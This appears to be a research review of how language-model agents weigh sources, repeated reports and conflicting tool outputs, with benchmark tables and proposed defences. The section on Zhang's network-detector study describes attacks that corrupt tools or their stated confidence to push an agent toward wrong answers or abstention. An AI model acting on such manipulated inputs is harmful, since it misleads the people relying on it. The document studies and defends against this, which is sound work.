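An agent that reads a claim on the web usually sees the site's name or address but no reliability score, so it has to rely on what its model learned about the site in training. A model that used this knowledge well would change its answer more when a reliable source contradicted it than when an unreliable one did.

### Well-rated and poorly rated news sites

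Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested how 13 models use the identity of a source, in about 670,000 trials. They asked each model a question with a numerical answer, such as Angola's teacher-to-pupil ratio in 1984. They then told it that a named news site had given a certain figure, and asked it to answer again. The figure was either the true answer or the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 2 or 3.

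The 132 sites had reliability scores that combined several published ratings. Half were above a cut-off for high reliability and half below it, with equal numbers at three levels of popularity, so the effects of reliability and popularity could be separated. The benchmark, Learn2Discern, has three main measures:

| Measure | What it calculates | Range across the 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Source discernment | Correlation between how far the model moves and how reliable the source is | 0.02 to 0.06 |
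| Truth discernment | Correlation between how far the model moves and how much closer the claim is to the truth than its first answer | −0.25 to 0.22 |
| Correct defence | Share of correct first answers that the model keeps when it sees a wrong claim | 53% to 92% |

For example, suppose the true figure is 60 and the model first says 50. Accepting a claim of 60 would remove its error of 10, while accepting a claim of 120 would increase the error to 60. A model with good truth discernment would move its answer further in response to the claim of 60 than to the claim of 120.

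Source discernment was close to zero in every model. When two sites made the same claim about the same question, the more reliable site caused the larger change only 51–52% of the time, with ties counted as half. Popularity had more influence than reliability, but both correlations were tiny (0.07 and 0.03).

GPT-5 had the best truth discernment and correct defence, but its source discernment was 0.03, below GPT-4o's 0.06. Newer and larger models were generally better at recognising implausible figures, but not consistently better at distinguishing sources. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that general reasoning helps models recognise such figures, but that distinguishing sources requires knowledge about particular sites.

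The models might have discounted every source because they knew what it said only from the user. To test this, the researchers presented the claim to two models as a search result, and source discernment stayed near zero.

The correlation probably understates how much models use reliability, because the size of a change also depends on how far the claim is from the first answer. The comparison of two sites avoids that problem, but frequent ties would move its result towards 50%. A site's rating may also be a poor guide to whether the site would copy an old statistic correctly.

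### Misjudging a source and failing to use a judgement

A model can fail at source discernment because it doesn't know which sites are reliable, or because it knows but doesn't use that knowledge. Ashkinaze and colleagues separated these causes by prompting the model to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1, then change its answer more for a reliable site than for an unreliable one.

The models' ratings of the sites had a correlation of 0.41 with the published scores, so they were informative but inaccurate for many sites. The correlation between a model's own ratings and the size of its changes was 0.46, so even with explicit instructions, the models followed their ratings only loosely. The 0.46 figure may overstate how closely they followed them, because each model rated the site after seeing the claim and may have lowered its rating if the number was implausible.

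The prompt raised source discernment to 0.089, which is still low. Telling the model to treat the task as Bayesian updating also improved source discernment, but made it abandon more correct answers. First asking it whether its original answer was correct improved correct defence, and step-by-step reasoning improved two measures of truth discernment.

An agent system could ask for the site's rating before showing the model the claim, then have code weight the claim by that rating. This would address the model's failure to use the rating, but not errors in the rating itself. Ashkinaze and colleagues did not test this approach.

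### Institutions, individuals and repetition

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) examined how models respond to different types of source, using invented sources so that the reputations of real ones would not affect the results. The researchers gave 13 downloadable models two tables about a fictional person, building or other subject. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and each named a government agency, a newspaper, a social media account or a private individual as its source. The researchers measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they added the sources' names.

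The models favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to either individuals or social media accounts. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, but a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

A model's stated view of which source was more credible did not reliably predict its choices. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model called one source more credible but favored the other when the tables conflicted.

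Repetition reversed the preference for institutions. When a table from one social media account appeared twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's table, although the second copy added no evidence. Preferences shifted by about 30 percentage points on average. Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore the original preference.

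Schuster and colleagues then trained a copy of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer probabilities when a table was repeated as the original model gave without the repetition. They used newspapers and private individuals as sources in training, and governments and social media accounts in testing. Combined with a prompt about credibility, the training reduced the effect of repeating a table with no source from 45.9 to 9.6 points. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for government tables over tables with no source.

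The repeated tables were exact copies, which ordinary software could have removed. The training would be more useful if it also worked on reworded copies, but the researchers did not test that. The training also preserves the original model's preferences, whether or not they are justified.

### Familiar names in search results

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of items that had the same meaning but were attributed to different real publishers, journals or shops. The larger models strongly preferred some sources to others, and models with strong preferences largely agreed with each other.

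Some of these preferences made sense. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons when the papers were about health, but in only 19% when they were about computer vision. Other preferences were harder to justify. Some models favoured news outlets with fewer followers, and giving a source's age as a founding year instead of a number of years could change how it affected their choices.

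Khan and colleagues also tested models on real articles about 3,855 news events, three for each event, from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little, and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist ones. Specific instructions worked better in a separate test with Amazon sellers. When told to prioritise price, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48%.

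News selection has no single right answer, so that test shows that a source's identity influences models' choices, but not necessarily that it makes them wrong. Shopping results can be checked more directly. In *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), Song, Park and colleagues had 12 agents search the live web for products, hotels and academic papers. A separate model, which couldn't see the sources, judged which of the user's requirements each result met.

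The researchers compared pairs of results in which one result met one more requirement than the other, counting only cases where the agent chose exactly one. When the worse result came from a source the agent preferred and the better one from a source it avoided, the agent chose the worse result 68% of the time. When the sources were swapped, it did so 2% of the time, and when both sources were neutral, 19% of the time.

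Preferred sources may have had advantages that the list of requirements missed, such as clearer descriptions. Song and colleagues therefore swapped the source labels on pairs of results and left the text unchanged. In shopping, models chose a result 19 to 65 percentage points more often when it had a preferred source's label than when it had an avoided source's label. The effect was smaller for hotels and papers, but it went in the same direction for every model.

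Training can create this kind of preference. The researchers trained three small models to choose the better of two products from invented shops. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models later chose that shop 70–75% of the time when both products were equally good. When each shop had the better product in half of the examples, no preference developed. The same balanced training removed most of an existing preference for Amazon.

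An agent can reasonably rely on a source's reputation when a result omits information. When a preferred shop's listing gave no price, some agents assumed the shop would be cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both listings reduced the preference in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 percentage points. The models still chose the preferred shop's product 59–94% of the time, though differences between the products may explain part of this.

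These strong preferences are compatible with the near-zero scores on Learn2Discern. In that test, the model weighs a claim against its own answer, and its score rises only if its reactions match the sites' reliability. In the selection tests, the model chooses between similar options, so a slight preference can decide the outcome, whether or not the preferred source is more reliable.

### Real pages that disagree

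To weigh claims by their sources, an agent has to track which claim came from which page. Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* with 1,814 questions, such as whether to avoid dairy products during a cold. Each question came with about ten web pages of roughly 2,000 words, and the pages contradicted each other on 57% of the questions. The model had to group the pages by answer, state each answer and list the reasons for it.

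| | Grouping pages | Finding the answers | Finding the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| People | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.28 |

All scores run from 0 to 1. The last two rely on keyword matching, which can miss a correct answer that is worded differently. This may partly explain why people also scored low. In about a quarter of its responses, GPT-4.1 left out a page or put one in two groups. Current models are much stronger than the ones tested, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

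Another benchmark, CONFACT, introduced in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, tests whether information about outlets helps a model reach the right verdict. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran web searches on claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged, and kept the claims for which the results conflicted. One claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit international football over comments by President Macron. The results included a BBC page and a conflicting page from Mehr News Agency, which the ratings site Media Bias/Fact Check lists as untrustworthy.

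The table covers the 287 claims on which human reviewers confirmed a conflict. It shows the average of the F1 scores for true and false claims, on a scale of 0 to 100. Calling every claim false would be right 82% of the time but would score only 45.

| Use of outlet ratings | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, direct answer | 63.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| Remove pages from low-rated outlets | 63.0 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
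| Rank passages partly by outlet rating | 60.5 | 61.7 | 64.1 |
| Show the rating beside each passage | 66.5 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| None, step-by-step reasoning | 65.5 | 64.3 | 68.0 |
| Show the rating, step-by-step reasoning | 66.1 | 67.8 | 72.4 |

A majority vote across the passages scored only 49. Showing the model the ratings raised its score in every comparison, by up to 4.5 points, but only 51 of the claims were true, so the smaller gains could be chance. Removing low-rated outlets made almost no difference, and using ratings to rank passages lowered scores by 3 to 6 points. Ge and colleagues explain that a credible outlet may not have the most relevant passage, and that a model may need to see a misleading claim to reject it. Adding background information that a language model had compiled on unrated outlets did not clearly improve scores further.

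### Reputation as a starting point

Reputation is useful when an agent first encounters a site and has no record of the site's answers. The model may already have information about the site, such as that it belongs to a medical journal or has a history of false stories. The CONFACT results suggest that giving the model such information alongside the evidence can improve its verdicts.

A source's identity is less useful when it mainly reflects fame. Learn2Discern measured popularity with PageRank, but most of the trustworthy sites in the Knowledge-Based Trust study did not rank highly on it, so an agent that follows popularity would overlook many good sites. Song and colleagues warn that this preference for popular sites could grow stronger if developers train new models on the agent's choices.

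A source with a good reputation can also be wrong. Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged only 30% of the misleading sources in CONFACT as unreliable. Reputation also doesn't settle conflicts caused by outdated pages or differences of opinion, as in the examples in *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025).

Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but point out that lobbying can influence institutions, and that institutions can drown out marginalised people who know more about their own situation. Expertise can matter more than the type of source. They cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

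Names are also easy to imitate. Khan and colleagues found that models usually treat similar-looking versions of a name alike, which could help an impostor. Models can also treat two names for the same source differently. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name, but in only 53% under its real handle on X, @apfactcheck. An agent should therefore confirm who runs a site or account before giving it credit for a well-known name.

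The reliability an agent assigns to unknown sources determines how many of them it takes to outweigh a reputable one. With the log-odds weights from truth discovery, no number of unknown sources rated at 0.5 can outweigh a reputable source on a yes/no question. If they are rated at 0.6, six independent ones outweigh a source rated at 0.9.

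## How models count repeated reports

Six websites can outweigh one reputable source only if they didn't all take their claim from the same place. News outlets often share a source. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-identical text and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. This is a lower bound because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and so missed many copies.

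They also labelled 150 of the matched pairs by the reason for the match:

| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same news-agency story | 52 |
| Outlets with the same owner | 40 |
| Other syndicated material, such as columns | 22 |
| Same press release | 8 |
| One outlet republished another's article | 1 |
| False match, such as two similar login pages | 27 |

Ignoring lines that appear in many articles removed most of the false matches and left the overall share at 18.9%.

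### Three reprints instead of one report

Metales and colleagues then tested whether language models treat reprints as extra evidence. They made up claims about invented people, such as "Ta Tasken was born in Lima", so that the models couldn't check them against what they already knew. Four models judged 80 false claims after reading reports from invented outlets. Some prompts included a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. The table shows the share of false claims that each model accepted.

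| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three reports in different words | Three identical reports and the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| phi4 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The models had no way to tell false claims from true ones, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so accepting a claim wasn't a mistake in itself. Their mistake was accepting it more often after it was reprinted. Two reprints add no evidence to the first report, but they raised acceptance from 6% to 71% in Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% in phi4. Without the note, a model might reasonably assume that three outlets had each confirmed the claim. The note ruled that out, yet it made no significant difference to either model.

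Llama 3.2 seems to have counted outlets, since it accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet. phi4 still accepted 62% of them, so it responded to the repetition as well as to the number of outlets.

Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake by overcorrecting. It accepted 64% of the claims when it read one report, but none when it read three reports and the note. Three reprints of a story are as strong evidence as the story itself, so learning that the reports share a source should bring acceptance back to about 64%. With the note, the model also rejected every true claim about an invented person. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning and did not count sources.

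The forced choice between "true" and "false" exaggerated the drop. When the model could also answer "unsure", it accepted 11% of the claims after one report, and it answered "unsure" every time when given the note. Still, a mistaken note could make an agent doubt well-supported news. Labelling three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story cut acceptance from 100% to 36%.

### Recognising a shared origin without using it

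These four models are well behind the best current ones, but some newer models also fail to use what they know about a report's origin. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical papers, since one clinical trial often leads to several publications. One case used the claim that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. GPT-5.5 first read a report on a trial called STRIVE, then either a later analysis of STRIVE or a report on a separate trial, ARISE.

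When asked directly which paper was independent, GPT-5.5 chose ARISE in all ten attempts. But when it had to weigh the evidence for the claim in five separate conversations, it marked the later STRIVE analysis as independent confirmation every time. The same happened with two other treatments. GPT-5.5 recognised word-for-word repeats as duplicates, so the error was specific to new papers about an old trial.

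When GPT-5.5 was told to group papers by trial, its error rate on two further treatments fell from four attempts in five to none, and it still gave credit to the independent trials. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, kept making the error every time. The test shows that the failure happens, but it covered too few treatments to show how common it is.

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) distinguished repetition from new evidence more finely, using invented scenarios that stated where each report came from. They first repeated a report, then had a second speaker pass on the same observation, and finally gave that speaker a separate observation. The table shows how many percentage points each step shifted three models' choices.

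| Model | Repeated report | Second speaker, same observation | Second speaker, separate observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |

All three models responded most to the separate observation, as they should. Repetition had almost no effect on GPT-5.4, moved Claude Opus 4.7 somewhat toward the repeated claim, and moved GPT-6 Sol away from it.

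Zhang and colleagues also found that some models identified the more reliable source but didn't use its record when answering. In this test, two sources disagreed. One had been right in seven of eight earlier reports, the other in four of eight. Nothing else in the scenario favoured either source, so the answer should have followed the better record. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, but swapping the two records never changed its answer. GPT-6 Sol changed its answer every time. Adding a rule for weighing evidence increased the effect of swapping the records in two other Qwen models, from 25 to 64 points in one and from 18 to 65 in the other.

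### Showing the model one report per chain

An agent system can remove copies before the model reads them instead of relying on the model's judgement. Metales and colleagues group copies into chains and show the model only the earliest report in each. They tested this on 15,084 real news articles to which they had added true or false claims. The false claims spread through reprints, rewrites by a language model, or two colluding sources that told the same lie in separate articles. The table shows the share of claims that two models accepted.

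| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, reprinted | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| False, rewritten | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| False, rewritten with invented details | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| False, from two colluding sources | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| True | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

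The defence removed most of the copied false claims. The first row overstates how well it works, because the same software had originally found those chains of reprints, but the result for the rewrites doesn't have this problem. The defence also reduced acceptance of true claims by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama 3.2. The drop was larger for Llama 3.2 because repetition had also been leading it to accept true claims.

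Removing copies helps less when a model already believes a single report. In a simulated news stream, Gemini 2.5 Flash still accepted 65% of copied lies after the copies were removed, down from 75%. Removing copies also does nothing against colluding sources, because they don't copy each other's articles.

A simpler rule accepts any claim that appears in two separate chains, without using the model. On the real articles, this rule accepted 99% of the colluding lies but only half of the true claims, because the other half came from a single source.

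How software divides text into records affects how much weight models give it, so the grouping has to be right. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small models the same 160 words of evidence in the same order, either as one record or as four. Splitting one document into four records raised its influence on the answer by 10 to 33 percentage points, and merging four separate sources into one record lowered their influence by 9 to 32 points. A search tool that cuts a long page into several passages may therefore give that page extra weight by accident.

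### Copies in different words

Rewording doesn't make a copy less persuasive. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models documents that contradicted their initial answers to contested questions. Paraphrases of one document changed more answers than several distinct documents did (70% versus 63% for Llama 3.1 70B). However, when an answer did change, it took slightly more paraphrases than distinct documents.

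Rewording hides a copy from ordinary detection software. The detector that Metales and colleagues used breaks each article into overlapping runs of five words and links two articles if they share at least 60% of all the runs that appear in either. It still linked 92% of reprints to their originals after an editor had removed the agency's name and cut the ending.

However, changing one word can break up to five of the five-word runs. If a rewriter changed one word in five at random, only about a third of the runs would survive (0.8⁵), and the overlap would be about 20%. Language models change more than that. When three models each rewrote 200 articles, the typical overlap was 4% to 6%, and the detector missed all 600 rewrites.

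Rewording an article changes its phrases more than its facts, so Metales and colleagues built a second test, which lists the names, dates, numbers and quotations in two similar articles. If fewer than 40% of the items in the later article are new, the test classifies it as a copy, because a rewriter mostly reuses the original details. An independent reporter usually finds another witness or figure.

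| Later article | Share the test called a copy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite by phi4 | 91% |
| Rewrite by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Rewrite by Llama 3.2 | 81% |
| Rewrite by phi4 with invented details | 74% |
| Journalist's article based on the same source | 17% |
| Independent report of the same event | 1% |

The test corrects most of the errors caused by automatic rewriting, and it produced the results for rewritten claims in the earlier table. It works much less well on ordinary journalism, because journalists who work from a press release or wire story usually add names and figures. It also can't distinguish a repetition from a contradiction, since "the minister confirmed" and "the minister denied" contain the same names. Bara proved that the text of reports can't always reveal copying, so an agent also needs outside information. Credits, ownership records and publication times could reveal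 some of the remaining links.

### What three reports from one source are worth

Keeping only one report per source is right if the others are pure copies, but separate reports from one source can each add information. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) built artificial cases in which they could calculate exactly how much each report adds.

Each case has a yes/no question and two sources. A source forms one reading of the answer and issues three reports of it, each of which may misstate the reading. Any single report is right 65% of the time. Cases differ in whether the errors arise in the shared reading or separately in each report. Dependence is the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source.

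| Dependence | Reading is right | Report misstates the reading | Three agreeing reports multiply the odds by | Equivalent independent reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 6.4 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 75% | 20% | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 69% | 10% | 2.2 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 1.9 | 1.0 |

In the second row, if the answer is yes, a source can issue three "yes" reports in two ways. Either its reading is right and all three reports state it accurately, or its reading is wrong and all three misstate it. The probability is 0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³, or 0.387. If the answer is no, the same calculation gives 0.135. The three reports therefore multiply the odds of "yes" by 0.387/0.135, or 2.87. One report multiplies them by 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. Since 1.86 to the power 1.7 is about 2.87, the three reports are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones. The earlier formula for dependent numerical reports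 would give 1.9.

### When counting each source once makes answers worse

Shao and colleagues gave four models all the numbers they needed to calculate the exact probability. Each model answered 2,976 cases twice, once with an instruction to count only the earliest report from each source and once without it.

The instruction to count only each source's earliest report is correct at a dependence of 1, where the later reports are copies. At a dependence of 0, it discards four of six independent reports. Suppose "yes" and "no" start out equally likely. One source reports "yes" three times, and the other reports "no" and then "yes" twice. Counting all five "yes" reports and the one "no" gives odds of 1.86⁴, or about 12 to 1, in favor of "yes", a probability of 92%. Counting only the earliest reports leaves one "yes" and one "no", so the probability stays at 50%.

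Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave answers within 0.001 of the exact probability in nearly every case. With it, they gave the rule's answer in all 744 cases with independent reports. Their reasoning was still correct, but the instruction made them discard good evidence, so their average squared error rose from almost zero to 0.044, a typical error of about 21 percentage points.

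Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreeing reports from one source. When the reports were copies (a dependence of 1), it treated three of them as 2.9 independent reports, so the instruction reduced its squared error by 0.030. When the reports were independent (a dependence of 0), the instruction increased the error by the same amount. Haiku followed the instruction about equally often in both conditions (729 and 727 of 744 cases).

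GPT-6 Luna erred differently, often repeating the starting probability instead of adjusting it for the reports. With independent reports, the instruction reduced Luna's squared error by 0.014, although Luna gave the rule's answer in only 165 of 744 cases. In 164 of those 165, the rule's answer was the same as the starting probability. The instruction seems to have helped by making Luna use the reports more, even though Luna didn't follow the rule.

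A model can therefore obey a rule without benefiting from it. A developer who checked only obedience would rate the instruction a complete success with Opus and Sol, the two models whose performance it hurt most. The benefit depends on how much evidence the rule discards and how badly the model weighed the evidence without it.

A better rule is to take the majority of each source's three reports. This also counts every source once, but with independent reports its error is less than half as large (0.019 instead of 0.045). Shao and colleagues also tried a note telling the model that copies add nothing, that different reports from one source may add something, and that it should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. The note never raised any of the four models' squared error by more than 0.0002. But when the reports were copies, it reduced Haiku's squared error by only 0.003, compared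 with 0.030 for the strict instruction.

Notes about sources can also make models too cautious. *Copies or Sources?* (Gao and colleagues, 2026), cited by Shao and colleagues, found that statements about sources can weaken a model's response to documents that aren't copies.

In practice, agents seldom know exactly how much their sources depend on each other. In a smaller test, Shao and colleagues described the dependence only in words, on a four-level scale. Opus matched the exact probability in 32% of cases and Sol in 44%, so even these models may have more to gain from a rule when the numbers are missing. A developer can test this by running the same model with and without the rule on questions with known answers and comparing the errors.

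## Checking disputed claims and deciding when a check is worth its cost

An agent that can't tell how its sources depend on each other can check a claim independently by looking for evidence that none of them can influence. For a disputed departure time, the agent could look at the airline's schedule. Another travel website would be a weaker check, because it may use the same feed as one of the sites in dispute. In tests by Yang and colleagues, agents adopted fewer false outputs when their prompts asked for verification. But repeating a search that returns the same pages adds no new evidence.

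Sometimes the agent already has the evidence it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model classified the runs. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents use such evidence.

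### Four detectors, up to three of them wrong

Zhang's network-traffic study shows how much an independent check can help when tools contradict each other. Each item was a record of one network connection from a 2017 laboratory collection, and was either harmless or one of five kinds of attack. Two of the four detectors were right more than 99.99% of the time, and a third, which used simple rules, was right 99.3% of the time. The fourth could only label traffic as normal or anomalous, and was right 81.3% of the time.

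Zhang corrupted up to three detectors at once and made them all give the same wrong answer, reporting attacks as harmless and harmless traffic as an attack. Two small downloadable models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, received each detector's report and confidence level. They then classified the traffic by type or abstained, and abstentions counted as errors. The table shows the share of correct answers when the same detectors stayed corrupted throughout a test.

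| Method | None corrupted | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Vote weighted by measured reliability | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Dawid–Skene | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

With one corrupted detector, the models' accuracy fell to between 50% and 72%, including in tests where the fault moved from detector to detector. A vote weighted by each detector's reliability was still 98% accurate. With three corrupted detectors, every method failed, as expected when most sources share an error and no other evidence is available.

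The models mostly failed by abstaining. They gave the planted answer for at most 19% of connections when two detectors were corrupted, and for 39–52% when three were. Their explanations suggest they were counting tools. When they abstained, 94% of the explanations mentioned conflict between the tools, even if three of the four agreed. When they gave the planted answer, 95% mentioned how many tools supported it.

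A wrong tool's stated confidence can also make an agent abstain. Zhang corrupted one detector and changed only the confidence it reported. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 1% of connections when the wrong detector reported 50% confidence and on 13% when it reported 99%, but it hardly ever adopted the wrong answer. A larger Qwen model abstained more often than the 7B model at every confidence level. An attacker who controls one tool could therefore stop such an agent from reaching a verdict without persuading it to accept a wrong one.

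The models had trouble even when nobody had tampered with the tools. On 300 disagreements between uncorrupted detectors, Llama-3.1-8B abstained 63% of the time and got 37% right. Asking it to reason step by step lowered the share it got right to 23%. The reliability-weighted vote and Dawid–Skene each resolved at least 99% of the same disagreements.

A method that uses the detectors' error rates can easily resolve these disagreements. If the two best detectors disagree with the other two, counting tools gives a tie, but the log-odds formula gives the best two a combined weight of about 21 and the others about 6. Zhang estimates that a model that abstained this often would pass about 2,400 easily resolved connections a day to human analysts.

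### Conflict-Aware Evidence Verification

Zhang's remedy, Conflict-Aware Evidence Verification (CAV), checks the detectors' answers against the raw traffic data, which the corrupted detectors could not alter. It works as follows:

1. Ignore the confidence that each detector reports, since a faulty or compromised detector can report any number.
2. Give each detector an equal vote. A report of "anomalous" supports every kind of attack.
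3. Measure the conflict, which is 1 minus the share of detectors that support the leading answer.
4. Compare the connection with known examples of each type. An answer's trust score is the distance to the nearest example of any other type, divided by the distance to the nearest example of the proposed type. A score above 1 supports the answer.
5. Accept the leading answer if the conflict is at most 0.25 and the check supports it. Otherwise, examine the case further.
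6. In those cases, take the two leading answers and choose the one with the higher trust score, provided that it is above 1. If neither score is above 1, abstain.

Suppose two detectors report that a connection is harmless and two report that it is a denial-of-service attack. The conflict is 0.5, so the case goes to step 6. Suppose also that the nearest known attack of that kind is at distance 2, the nearest harmless example is at 6, and the nearest example of any other type is at 5. The attack scores 5/2, or 2.5, and the harmless answer scores 2/6, or 0.33, so the rule reports an attack.

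Zhang also tested a version in which a language model made the decision in step 6. The model received the detectors' reports, their estimated reliabilities and the results of the check. This table uses the same conditions as the previous one.

| Method | None corrupted | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability-weighted vote, with the check as a fifth voter | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
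| CAV with the fixed rule | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| CAV with Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| CAV with Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| The check alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last row limits what we can conclude from the others, because the check was perfect on these connections and an agent could have ignored all four detectors. The results still show that a check is more useful for testing the leading answers than as one more vote, which a corrupted majority can outvote.

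The fixed rule matched or beat the language models unless three detectors were corrupted. With two corrupted detectors, the models were 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate than the rule, partly because they sometimes abstained. With three, the models did slightly better than the rule, but only one of the four gains was clearly larger than chance. In that condition, the rule abstained whenever the check supported neither of the two leading answers, which probably happened when the only honest detector was the one that can't name an attack.

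The models also misread the check. In an earlier version of CAV, they adopted the planted answer in 307 of the cases they had to decide. The check supported the right answer in all 307, but in 88% of them the model's explanation cited it as support for the wrong one. The rule can't make this mistake because it compares two numbers.

CAV saves computing time by skipping the model when it isn't needed. It passed 0.7% of connections to the model when no detector was corrupted, 54% when one was, and all of them when two or more were.

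### Why reliability weights made the check less useful

The earlier version of CAV weighted the detectors by their reliability, which it estimated for each batch with Dawid–Skene. When two detectors had the same persistent fault, their agreement made them appear almost perfectly reliable. The right answer was among the two leading candidates for only 60% of connections, and the method examined only 58% further. With equal votes, it examined every connection, and the right answer was among the candidates 99.5% of the time. Dropping the weights raised the fixed rule's accuracy from 0.77 to 1.00.

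Reliability weights are still useful for choosing an answer when few sources are wrong, as the first table shows. They are riskier for choosing which answers to check, because the agent may discard the correct answer before checking it. An agent that can run checks should keep more candidate answers than it would need for a vote.

The earlier version also told the models which features of the traffic had most influenced one of the detectors. Removing these details raised Qwen's accuracy from 0.77 to 0.96 when two detectors were persistently corrupted. Free information cannot make an ideal decision-maker worse off, as Stanford University's *Value-of-Information* points out, but it can distract a language model.

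### When the check itself is wrong

Real checks are sometimes wrong. Zhang simulated this by mislabelling 5–30% of the known examples, which lowered the accuracy of the check alone to between 0.90 and 0.59.

When at most one detector was corrupted, CAV was only about as accurate as the faulty check, and it sometimes overruled four correct detectors. Counting the check as a fifth vote instead kept accuracy at 0.98 or above, because the detectors outvoted its mistakes. CAV did better than the five-way vote when two or three detectors were corrupted. With three corrupted, CAV with a language model scored between 0.52 and 0.81, compared with 0.07 to 0.27 for the five-way vote.

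The best way to use an imperfect check therefore depends on how often several tools fail together. If they rarely do, the agent should count the check as one more source. If an attacker may control most of the tools, the agent should use the check to decide between their answers. In either case, the agent needs some cases with known answers to measure how accurate the check is.

When the check was wrong, the fixed rule abstained on 87–92% of connections, while Qwen adopted the check's mistake almost every time. The rule was safer here because a wrong check often supported an answer that no detector had given.

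The check also relied on the same raw traffic data as three of the detectors, so an attacker who disguised the traffic itself could have fooled them all.

### Accepting, checking or abstaining

An agent should weigh the time or money a check takes against the mistakes it is likely to prevent. Suppose an answer is right with probability 0.9, an error loses 20 units (dollars or minutes, for example), and abstaining loses 3. Accepting the answer loses 0.1 × 20 = 2 units on average, which is less than 3, so without a check the agent should accept.

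Now suppose a check is right 90% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong. Out of 100 such answers, the results would be:

| | Check confirms | Check contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 81 | 9 |
| Answer is wrong | 1 | 9 |

Abstaining has a loss of 3. If the check confirms the answer, the chance of an error is 1 in 82 and accepting has an expected loss of 0.24, so the agent should accept. If the check contradicts the answer, the chance of an error is 1 in 2 and accepting has an expected loss of 10, so the agent should abstain.

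Over 100 answers, this policy leads to one error, which costs 20, and 18 abstentions, which cost 54, for a total of 74. The average cost is 0.74 per answer, compared with 2.00 without the check. The difference, 1.26, is called the value of information, and the check is worth running if it costs less than that.

The withheld answer is right in half of those 18 abstentions. Abstaining is still justified, because a 50% chance of being right is too low to act on when the penalty for an error is 20.

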